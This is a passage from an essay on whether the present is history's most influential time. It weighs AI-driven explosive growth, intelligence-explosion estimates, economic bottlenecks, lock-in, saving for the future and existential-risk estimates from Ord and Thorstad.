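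Roodman is right that the shape of the past curve does not settle what comes next, but Garfinkel's objection removes the main reason for trusting a date such as 2047. Extending the curve would be justified only if growth had accelerated smoothly over thousands of years, and nobody can check that part of the record. If growth accelerated in jumps, history contains two clear examples, farming and industry, which are too few to show whether or when a third will come. A forecast of another acceleration therefore has to rely on the mechanism behind earlier accelerations and on whether it still works.

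### Why growth stopped accelerating

The mechanism no longer works in its original form. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to list how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the time of Christ took 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

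Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the change to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as people grow richer. Before the transition, extra output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas. Since then, extra output has raised incomes rather than population, so the most advanced economies have grown at a fairly steady rate per person for about 150 years.

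Even steady growth requires more and more research, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. In the model that the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), research effort has to grow 3% a year to keep the stock of ideas growing 1% a year. Rich countries have kept up by sending a rising share of their people into research, but that share cannot rise for ever.

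Frontier growth may already be fading. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argued that the century after 1870 was special because electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine could transform daily life only once. He predicted that American output per person would grow by just 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040. In *Fully Grown* (2020), the economist Dietrich Vollrath calculated that this growth fell from about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1% between 2000 and 2016. He attributed most of the drop to smaller families, an ageing population and slower gains in education. He saw these as signs of success because they followed from people becoming richer and women gaining control over their lives.

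Jones had shown in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) how growth could stop. If the population shrank by 1% a year and the number of researchers shrank with it, all future researchers together could do only as much work as today's researchers would do in 100 years. Knowledge would approach a ceiling, and living standards would stop rising while the population kept shrinking. Birth rates may recover, but many countries already have too few births to replace their populations.

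### AI in place of more people

Higher output once led to more workers and researchers, who raised output further. AI could restart that feedback by doing the work of additional people. It takes about 20 years to raise and educate a worker, and rich societies do not have more children when they can afford more. A company with a trained AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow, and it can buy more chips with the money the copies earn. The feedback would then run much faster than it did in the Malthusian era.

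Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which triples all four and raises output ninefold, to 36. If labour stopped growing with investment, as human populations have, the acceleration would weaken or stop.

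Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic theory, conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would bring the change sooner, but might not be enough to cause it alone.

The feedback may be strongest inside AI research. An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress that happens when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Whether one happens depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this growth in AI labour to population growth. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than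 enough AI researchers to double effort again, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down.

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reported estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If these held once AI did all of the research, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. The estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a period when human researchers and a growing stock of chips both contributed to progress. Automation had not yet raised researchers' productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

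Faster AI progress still has to reach the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines a technological feedback loop, in which advances in one field help research in others, with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. As with Roodman's curve, the equations stop being believable where output becomes infinite, but they would describe an extraordinary acceleration well before that point.

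In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that sustaining a tenfold increase in the pace of technological progress would require the number of researchers to grow by 40% a year instead of about 4%. Humans cannot reproduce or retrain that fast, but the number of AI systems might grow at that rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical experiments and equipment shortages to slow progress, but probably not enough to prevent a century's worth of it in less than a decade.

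### How much bottlenecks would slow it

Many economists think the bottlenecks are much more serious. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If production requires many different tasks and none can easily replace another, the slowest tasks, which Jones calls weak links, hold back the rest.

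Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Let *s* be those tasks' share of the economy and *σ* a measure of how easily one task can replace another, from 0 (not at all) upwards. When *σ* is below 1, output is multiplied by (1/(1−*s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with their preferred *σ* of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth. Each gain would happen only once, and growth would then return to its old rate.

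The answer depends heavily on *σ*. When *σ* is 0.5, automating cognitive work raises output by 50%. At 0.75 output more than triples, and at 1 it becomes infinite. The calculation also leaves out anything the machines might discover, such as ways to automate the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore built a second model in which automation produces ideas, and ideas lead to more automation.

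They ran the model with two assumptions about how fast machines improve relative to workers. In the first, machines improve by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have across American business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve by 9.5 points a year, as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2%, comes close to 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060. If some essential tasks always need people, growth instead eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

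The historical estimate behind the slower run is unreliable because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated in each period, a measurement they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their minimum figure for the machines' advantage across American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They also describe the paper as preliminary. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor (2026), quotes 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario, rather than close to 10%. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

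Weak links are a good reason to doubt that capable software alone would transform the economy, but a weaker reason to doubt explosive growth once AI systems can also run laboratories, build factories and control robots, because fewer weak links would remain. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation moves fast enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, and whether some tasks will always need a person. Past automation is a poor guide to this, because earlier machines could not do the research needed to improve themselves.

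### Forecasts and the figures so far

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which most economists were far from expecting explosive growth. The survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts were typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

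The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid-progress scenario, in which by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a good chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for annual growth was 3.5%. Their 80% range for 2050 was 1% to 7%, far below explosive growth (about 30% a year or more). As reasons for slower growth, they cited the decades firms took to make good use of electricity and personal computers, shortages of energy and chips, and ageing populations.

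Some also said that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. This is true, but it is an induction from earlier eras, much like MacAskill's, so such forecasts are not fully independent evidence that AI won't break the pattern. The low figure for the rapid scenario is also hard to reconcile with growth theory, unless important weak links remain even when robots outperform people at nearly everything, or firms take decades to install the robots.

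Productivity has improved lately, but not by enough to show that an explosion has begun. American output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Gordon had expected about 1.2% a year, so the slowdown he predicted has not yet happened. But the improvement of 0.7 percentage points is about as large as the one economists associate with the computer boom of the late 1990s, and the period it covers began three years before ChatGPT came out.

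Building data centres for AI also adds to output before anyone uses them. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have created 319,000 American construction jobs beyond the industry's normal trend since 2022, as IBTimes UK reported in *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). A building boom can raise growth for a few years without starting the feedback between output and ideas.

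Firms are taking up AI quickly but mostly using it lightly. The Census Bureau finds that 25% of American businesses use it. Among those with at least 250 employees, the share was about 41% in October 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so part of the apparent jump from earlier years comes from the new wording. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year.

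In December 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that fewer than 10% of people use AI for work every day. It estimated that adoption so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth (Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026). Most of these gains have yet to appear in the statistics, because firms must first reorganise their work. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted a gain of less than 0.1 points a year over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted 0.7. If firms achieve what the OECD thinks possible, Acemoglu's forecast was too low. But even a gain of 0.6 points would leave growth far below 30%.

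These figures do not rule out an explosion. In Hanson's account, a new growth mode is hard to see while it is still a small part of the economy. In Christiano's example, the automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it might add 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later, 10. There would be only a few years' warning in national statistics, so the lack of acceleration so far is weak evidence against an explosion in the 2030s.

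### What each path would mean

Growth could stay near 2% for the next few dozen centuries. The present would then be unusual compared with the past but not with the future, and fast growth would fail the third condition, that a feature must fade soon enough to matter to someone deciding whether to save. Yet this is the hardest path to explain. With a level or falling human population and ideas getting harder to find, AI would have to supply just enough extra research to keep growth steady without making it take off. Jones and Tonetti's slower run comes close to this for several decades, but growth still keeps rising.

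If growth fades instead, because populations shrink and AI falls short of expectations, the third condition is easier to meet. The age of fast growth might have lasted only three or four centuries, with us near its end. But world output grew fastest between about 1960 and 1975, so people alive then would have a better claim than we do to living at the exceptional moment. The slowdown would also have to last, and AI might restart growth in 2300. A collapse like the one in Roodman's simulation would end fast growth sooner, but might also destroy the savings.

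Explosive growth would fit the bolder claim best. At 30% growth a year, the economy would need several present-day world economies for every atom in the galaxy after about 620 years. Karnofsky's figure for 2% growth is 8,200 years. Explosive growth would therefore have to end within the thousand years that matter to a patient donor, and growth would be slower in the centuries after that. The peak would still be ahead of us, perhaps by a few years and perhaps by much longer, so the people alive at the peak would have the best claim to living at an exceptional time.

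## Does fast growth make the present more influential than later centuries?

MacAskill calls the appeal to rapid growth the strongest argument against his view. But fast growth alone doesn't give anyone power over the long-run future. Everyone could become ten times richer over a century, and people in later centuries could still be just as free to choose their own course. The argument needs a further claim about technology to connect fast growth to high influence.

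### From fast invention to high influence

If the long-run future depends mainly on how people handle a few technologies, such as AI or especially dangerous weapons, then a century of rapid invention is more likely than a slower one to produce one of them. MacAskill accepts this reasoning. He argues that unusually fast growth cannot last much longer than 10,000 years, so even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of such growth should give at least a 10% chance to our living in the most influential 10,000 years.

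This is a large concession. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years, there are ten million centuries to come, and if all were equally likely to be the most influential, each would have a 1 in 10 million chance. Spreading 10% over a hundred centuries gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance, ten thousand times as much. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill put the chance that ours is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, after allowing for growth and four similar considerations, though he said these figures felt "very made-up".

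An eventful century does not necessarily give each person more influence. MacAskill points out that the twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but a single altruist might have achieved more in the seventeenth because only a fifth as many people were alive then. Industrial economies grow about twenty times as fast as farming economies did. If decisive inventions also come twenty times as often, but five times as many people compete to influence each one, a person's influence rises only about fourfold.

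### What an early lock-in does to later eras

Shulman, commenting on the 2019 post, gave a reason to expect influence to be concentrated in particular eras. He argued that the chance of lock-in (an event after which the values or institutions that govern the future can hardly be changed) should depend more on the level of technology than on how many years pass. Nobody in 1600 could have fixed a society's values permanently, and another thousand years at the same level of technology would not have changed that. The danger grows as people approach the technologies that would make permanent control or extinction possible, and a society that develops quickly reaches them sooner.

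Once lock-in has happened, people in later eras have nothing left to decide, which Shulman calls pre-emption. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that lock-in or extinction settles the future for good. The chance that the future is still open is 37% after 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. A donor who plans to act in the distant future is therefore relying on neither lock-in nor extinction happening first.

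C. S. Lewis described the extreme case in *The Abolition of Man*, in a passage that Shulman passed on to MacAskill. Lewis imagined "one dominant age" that resists its ancestors' influence more successfully than any other and learns to make all later generations whatever it pleases. For the sake of argument, he placed it in the hundredth century AD. Pre-emption gives us reason to expect less influential ages after the dominant one, but it doesn't help show that the dominant age is ours.

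In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris accepts the inductive argument's premise that influence has plausibly been rising. But he thinks it has risen along with existential risk, which must fall almost to zero if humanity is to have a very long future, so he concludes that the rise in influence cannot continue. He doubts that the most important events will happen this decade, but he finds it plausible enough that they will happen this century to justify preparing for them.

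Shulman's argument covers only influence that comes from the chance to determine the long-run future. In reply, MacAskill imagined a world in which nobody can affect the very long run. The most influential people in that world would be those who know best how to turn resources into short-term benefits, and they would presumably live far in the future.

Shulman also thinks that population growth favours earlier eras, because each person's share of total influence shrinks as the population grows. If people settle other galaxies, they might be billions of times as numerous as when they settled the solar system. If the chance of lock-in were similar at both stages, a unit of resources would do far less at the later one. MacAskill called this a really important comment and said his post should have included these points. But he replied that a small population is no advantage if there is nothing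 to decide, or if nobody knows how to decide it well. Our efforts might do no better than chance until we have computers the size of solar systems, in which case the most influential people would live in a very crowded era. Shulman accepted that this could happen, just as a random lottery ticket could win, but didn't think it was a good bet.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that exactly one technology will settle the long-run future, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between today's level of technology and the highest possible level, measured by world output. Karnofsky's calculation for the galaxy puts the limit at about 3×10^70 times present output, so roughly 70 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) remain.

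A century of growth at 2% a year multiplies output by about 7, which is 0.86 of an order of magnitude, or 1.2% of the total. The chance that the decisive technology arrives in that century is therefore 1.2%. A century at 30% a year covers about 11 orders of magnitude, so the chance rises to 16%.

Pre-emption matters more if there are several such technologies. The last column of the table shows the case where there are ten, scattered at random over the 70 orders of magnitude, and the first to arrive settles the future. Each cell gives the chance that the future is settled this century, then the chance that it is settled next century.

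| Growth this century, then next century | One decisive technology | Ten, of which the first settles everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, then 2% | 1.2%, then 1.2% | 12%, then 10% |
| 30%, then 2% | 16%, then 1.2% | 83%, then 2% |
| 2%, then 30% | 1.2%, then 16% | 12%, then 74% |
| 30%, then 30% | 16%, then 16% | 83%, then 15% |

With steady growth at 2%, this century has little or no advantage over the next. Explosive growth gives this century a large advantage if it happens now, but favors our successors if it happens after 2100. Pre-emption makes the most difference in the last row, where growth continues at 30% but the next century matters much less because the future has probably been settled by then.

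The result depends most on the assumption that decisive technologies are spread evenly. If the only such technology lies somewhere in the next five orders of magnitude of growth, a century at 2% has a 17% chance of reaching it. If it lies beyond the next twenty, neither this century nor the next has any chance of reaching it, even if growth is 2% in this century and 30% in the next. The result also depends on where growth ends. If it ended after ten more orders of magnitude, a century at 2% would cover 8.6% of the distance. Nobody has good evidence about where such technologies lie, so the 1.2% and 16% figures are useful mainly for comparing growth rates.

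History provides weak evidence about how common decisive technologies are. One commenter on the 2019 post estimated that output has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude over human history. If seventy decisive technologies were spread evenly over past and future growth, the chance of having met none so far would be less than 1 in 1,000, while with ten it would be more than one in three. Decisive technologies are therefore probably rare, though this assumes nuclear weapons were not decisive.

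Output is also an imperfect measure of technology. MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about 50% in twenty years without using more energy, so different measures of progress can give very different results even over a short period. Catch-up growth raises world output without new inventions, so output can overstate technological progress. In an intelligence explosion, output could instead understate it, because AI systems might invent new technologies years before factories and shops had changed enough to affect the growth figures.

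### The next few thousand years, or this century?

MacAskill's first caveat is that growth marks out a period of several thousand years, whereas a donor has to choose between this century and the next few. He therefore considers a weaker version of the hinge of history claim, that we are among the most influential people of only the next 1,000 years. He thinks fast growth gives little support even to that, because it makes any time in the next few centuries look about as influential as today. Mogensen agrees that the comparison with future people is the one that matters for saving.

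The example supports the caveat. A thousand years at 2% growth covers about 12% of the remaining distance, or about 1.2% per century. If there is only one decisive technology, a donor who waits a hundred years has the same 1.2% chance of being there when it arrives. Whether waiting is worthwhile then depends on what happens to the money. If a fund grows one percentage point a year faster than the economy, its share of the economy rises 2.7-fold in a century. A 1% yearly risk of losing the fund would cancel that gain almost exactly.

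If the fund were completely safe, even a sudden burst of growth might not justify spending now. In the second row of the table, growth is 30% this century and 2% afterwards, and after three centuries the fund's share of the economy would be about 20 times as large. Using it then, with a 1.2% chance that the decisive technology arrives, would be worth as much as using today's share with a 24% chance, which is better than the 16% available now. With ten technologies and pre-emption, the fund would have to last for more than four centuries before waiting became the better choice. Diminishing returns would reduce the benefit of waiting in both cases. Even so, influence has to fall a long way to outweigh compound interest, and the case for waiting depends heavily on whether a fund can last for centuries.

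Savings could also be useful on later occasions. MacAskill suggests that nations and companies might one day bid for the ownership of other solar systems, much as the United States bought land in the nineteenth century. The Louisiana Purchase cost $15 million, or about $250 million in today's money, for what is now 23% of American territory. Most bidders would care little about profits thousands of years away, so patient altruists might buy enormous influence cheaply. If such an auction took place in 2700, people who had saved for it would have been right to wait, provided that no earlier event had determined who would own those solar systems.

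### Planning during rapid change

MacAskill's second caveat is that fast growth may make altruists less influential. Most people care mainly about their own lifetimes, so they neglect projects whose benefits come only in the distant future. Altruists who care about the long run can carry out these projects in a stable world, but they lose this advantage when the world changes rapidly, because a reliable long-term plan would require them to predict inventions that nobody can foresee.

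MacAskill, in the comments on his post, cites Benjamin Franklin's bequest for loans to apprentices who wanted to start their own businesses as an example of a purpose too closely tied to its time. Explosive growth would make such plans obsolete much sooner. Ten years of growth at 30% would expand the economy as much as about 130 years at 2%, so a plan made at the start of that decade might be as outdated by the end as a plan from the 1890s is now.

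This caveat does not clearly favour saving, because a fund meant to last for centuries would have to survive the same upheavals, including changes in law, ownership and perhaps the nature of money. MacAskill thinks a fund with precise moral principles would be easier to hand down than one with a narrow practical purpose, but such principles would not protect it from confiscation.

The caveat also doesn't apply equally to all direct work. Shlegeris distinguishes between preparing for a particular event that may be a few decades away and building up resources, perhaps for billions of years, with no particular use in mind. Someone preparing for a technology expected in twenty years doesn't need to know what the world will be like in 2300. Rapid change therefore harms distant plans much more than near-term ones. It could still make near-term plans less valuable if several important technologies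 arrived within a few years and nobody had time to handle any of them carefully.

### More revolutions after AI

Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century, largely because of what AI might do. *Why this isn't the most important century* objects that a few profound technologies would not be enough to make it so, even if they affected every later century. Anyone making the claim also has to explain why progress must then stop, or why later centuries could not be more significant. AI might bring a revolution as large as the industrial one, and many others of the same size might follow.

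The chance that the AI revolution is the decisive one depends heavily on how many revolutions come after it. The commenter who estimated past growth in orders of magnitude counted two revolutions so far, farming and industry, with about two orders of magnitude of growth between them. If revolutions continue at that spacing, the remaining 70 orders of magnitude contain about 35 of them. If each is equally likely to be decisive, the chance for the AI revolution is about 3%.

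The best reply is that AI might bring many of the later revolutions forward. If one revolution occurs for every hundredfold growth in the economy, a century at 2% growth contains less than half a revolution, a century at 30% contains five or six, and faster growth would fit in more. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the galaxy's limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20.

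*The next technological revolution could come this century* reaches a similar possibility by assuming that the gaps between revolutions shrink by a constant factor. Using rough dates, about 290,000 years passed between the first humans and farming, and 10,000 between farming and industry, so the gap shrank about thirtyfold. Another thirtyfold reduction would put the next revolution around 2100, the one after that about eleven years later, and the following one within months. A single ratio is very little data, a limitation noted in the post. This extrapolation shows only that several revolutions close together would be compatible with the historical pattern.

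A later revolution could also be larger than the AI one without being more influential. If AI let some group lock in its values, every later invention would serve those values. Without such lock-in, people at the next revolution would have as much to decide as we do, and would know more. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who infers from the size of the AI revolution alone that ours is the most important century, but weaker against someone who has a separate reason to expect lock-in.

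MacAskill argues that it matters whether the present is the most influential time ever, even if it is enormously influential either way, because if some later time will be more influential still, altruists should try to pass their resources on to that time. Whether they should wait depends on when the later revolutions happen. Savers will have many more chances if the revolutions are spread over thousands of years, but a donor who waits a century will miss nearly all of them if they happen within a few decades of the first.

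### Which conditions growth meets

Growth at about 2% a year is new compared with the farming era, so it partly meets the first condition for defeating the inductive argument. But industrial growth began some 250 years ago, and MacAskill's comparisons with 1920 and 1970 fall within that period. If influence has risen since those years, it rose during fast growth, so continued fast growth is no reason to expect the rise to stop.

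Growth meets the second condition, that it raises influentialness, only if some technologies can settle the future and people can affect how that happens. If both are true, a century of 2% growth is more influential than a farming century with the same population and knowledge, though possibly not by much.

Steady growth does not meet the third condition, because it could continue for longer than a donor could save. Acceleration could meet it, either because growth peaks and then falls sharply or because a lock-in during the boom leaves later people with little to decide. In either case, the acceleration has to come soon, because a donor who expected it in two hundred years would have a reason to save until then.

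The fourth condition is the quality of the evidence. We know more about our own growth than any earlier society could have known about its own. Our statistics show that output has risen many times over within a few generations, and a scholar in 1600 had none like them. But these statistics establish only the part of the case that depends on steady growth. The evidence that growth will accelerate is much weaker.

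## Does the power to destroy ourselves set our time apart?

Fast growth matters to the argument mainly because it could bring a technology that settles the long-run future. Many people think such technologies began to arrive in 1945. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the American astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that intelligent creatures on many worlds might discover science and soon gain the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Philosophers now use "time of perils" for a limited period of unusually high existential risk, followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it.

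Parfit held a very similar view, and MacAskill believes Sagan influenced Parfit. Ord set out the view in detail in *The Precipice* (2020). As Mogensen explains, Ord argues that human-made risks to our survival first exceeded natural ones when nuclear weapons arrived. On this view, the danger will pass within a few centuries because people will have learned to control such technologies or will have spread to other planets.

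### How dangerous is nature?

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated natural risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long. The true risk is therefore almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, a rate that would have given us about a 10% chance of surviving this long. The genus *Homo* has existed for roughly ten times as long, which lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

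If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study the record, so our long survival might just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this possible bias is unlikely to affect their limits on natural extinction risk, which agree with how long other mammals and human-like species have typically lasted. Ord estimates the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000.

The method works well only for dangers that people have faced for a very long time. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the same reasoning, that record shows only that the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 has probably been below about 1 in 35. That limit is too high to be reassuring, so estimates of human-made risk have to rely on judgement.

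### Ord's estimate and later ones

Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he warned that his figures were meant to give the right order of magnitude rather than a precise probability. He went through the largest risks again in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

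| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next century | His view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | lower |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | higher |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |

Ord thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were no longer on the worst path, and because scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. For pandemics, the good news was that researchers had developed Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous to study them. Ord gave no new numbers, since none of the risks had changed enough to alter such rough estimates. In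 a 2025 interview, The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he still put the total risk at about one in six.

Other forecasters have given lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament for experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Ord's figure was 16 times the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 and 2.5 times the experts', so their estimates were about 1% and 6%. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Ord also counts catastrophes that some people survive but from which humanity never recovers.

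Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a newer project in which AI systems forecast an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. The largest disaster the project considers is the loss of a tenth of the world's population, far short of extinction. In 2026, the Lancet Commission on global health threats reviewed 17 dangers, including natural pandemics, and found that only two, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction by 2100, though it thought extinction from either was unlikely (UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*).

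Forecasters normally learn how good they are by making precise predictions and waiting, but Harford points out that this doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a partial test. Some of the tournament's questions have answers by 2030, so the institute can see whether the people who do best on those also hold different views about the long term. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, at least for AI, these probabilities don't come from any validated method.

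The level of risk is therefore very uncertain, but we can be much more confident that human-made dangers exceed natural ones. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 1% is a hundred times Ord's estimate of natural risk.

### Does the danger break the trend?

Human-made existential risk sets the whole period since 1945 apart from earlier history, not 2026 in particular. The risk already existed in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1970, the year MacAskill uses for comparison. It will still exist in 2150 unless something removes it first.

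By Ord's figures, the present is more dangerous than 1962. Pandemics and AI make up four-fifths of the total risk he estimates, and in 1962 nobody could engineer a virus or build a powerful AI system. But if the danger has grown because technology has advanced, further advances could increase it again. Ord also says that scientists know of no way an all-out war with today's nuclear arsenals would kill everyone. Humanity may therefore not yet have the power to destroy itself completely. If it doesn't, the people who first acquire that power will have a better claim than we do to living in an exceptional time.

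The danger also helps explain why influence rose. Donors could do nothing to prevent extinction in 1600, but by 1962 they could pay for work on arms control. Ord says such work helped convince the American government to create New START, the treaty whose end he was worried about. An extra donor can do a great deal in a field this small, where the MacArthur Foundation alone provided about 45% of the funding until it pulled out.

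If dangerous technology is one reason influence rose, more of it should raise influence further. Dangerous technology therefore defeats the inductive argument only if the danger later falls or people become less able to reduce it. Ord worries, for example, that more and more people will be able to make a deadly pathogen. If there were eventually too many of them for any policy to stop, the risk would be very high, but donors could do little to reduce it.

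### Why a long future needs the danger to fall

Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 1−*r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1−*r*)², and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of further centuries, which is (1−*r*)/*r*. If *r* is one in six, humanity can expect five more centuries, compared with about 10,000 centuries, or a million years, at Ord's rate for natural risk.

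In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this arithmetic against people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. If each century is worth *v*, and someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing the risk in later centuries, the benefit is *f* × *v*, whatever the level of risk. Even removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only one more century. Halving a 20% risk is ten times as likely to prevent a disaster as halving a 2% risk, but the future it saves is only about a tenth as long.

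Thorstad considers several ways that reducing risk could be worth more. If risk is 20% a century and the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of a present-day century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 present-day centuries. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

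If every century has the same risk and the same value *v*, preventing a fraction *f* of the risk in any one century gains *f* × *v*, no matter when that century comes. High risk alone therefore doesn't support the hinge of history claim.

A time of perils changes the result, because anyone who helps humanity through it also helps secure the long, safe future that follows. The table shows Thorstad's figures for the value, in present-day centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century until the perils end.

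| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of peril has to be short, and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, but can then expect a long life, with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

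Even a short time of perils does not necessarily favour acting now. If it lasts three centuries, with a 20% risk in each, humanity has a 51.2% chance of getting through. Cutting the risk to 18% in any one of those centuries raises this to 52.5%. For a donor who waits until the third century, that figure already includes the chance that humanity won't reach it, and by then the money will have grown and people will know more. If a unit of resources removes the same share of the danger in each century, the time of perils is a reason to act before it ends rather than at its start.

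But if donors wait until the perils are over and risk has dropped to 0.1% a century, cutting that risk by a tenth will be worth only a two-hundredth of what it would have been worth in the last century of the perils. A perfectly safe fund that grew one percentage point a year faster than the world economy would need more than 500 years to make up the difference. A drop this steep defeats the inductive argument for most donors, but only if it happens soon.

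### Will people grow wiser?

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall. People who think risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology should be more powerful still. To expect risk to fall, they need a reason to think that humanity will soon learn to manage it.

Sagan argued that people have gained power faster than wisdom, but that their wisdom may catch up. Ord develops this by treating humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom should increase quickly or how it would reduce risk so much. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people suffers about a twentieth of the loss in a global disaster, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent one. But cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% a century is a two-hundredfold reduction. Patience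 has similar limits, because voters might reject a government that cared far more about the distant future than they did.

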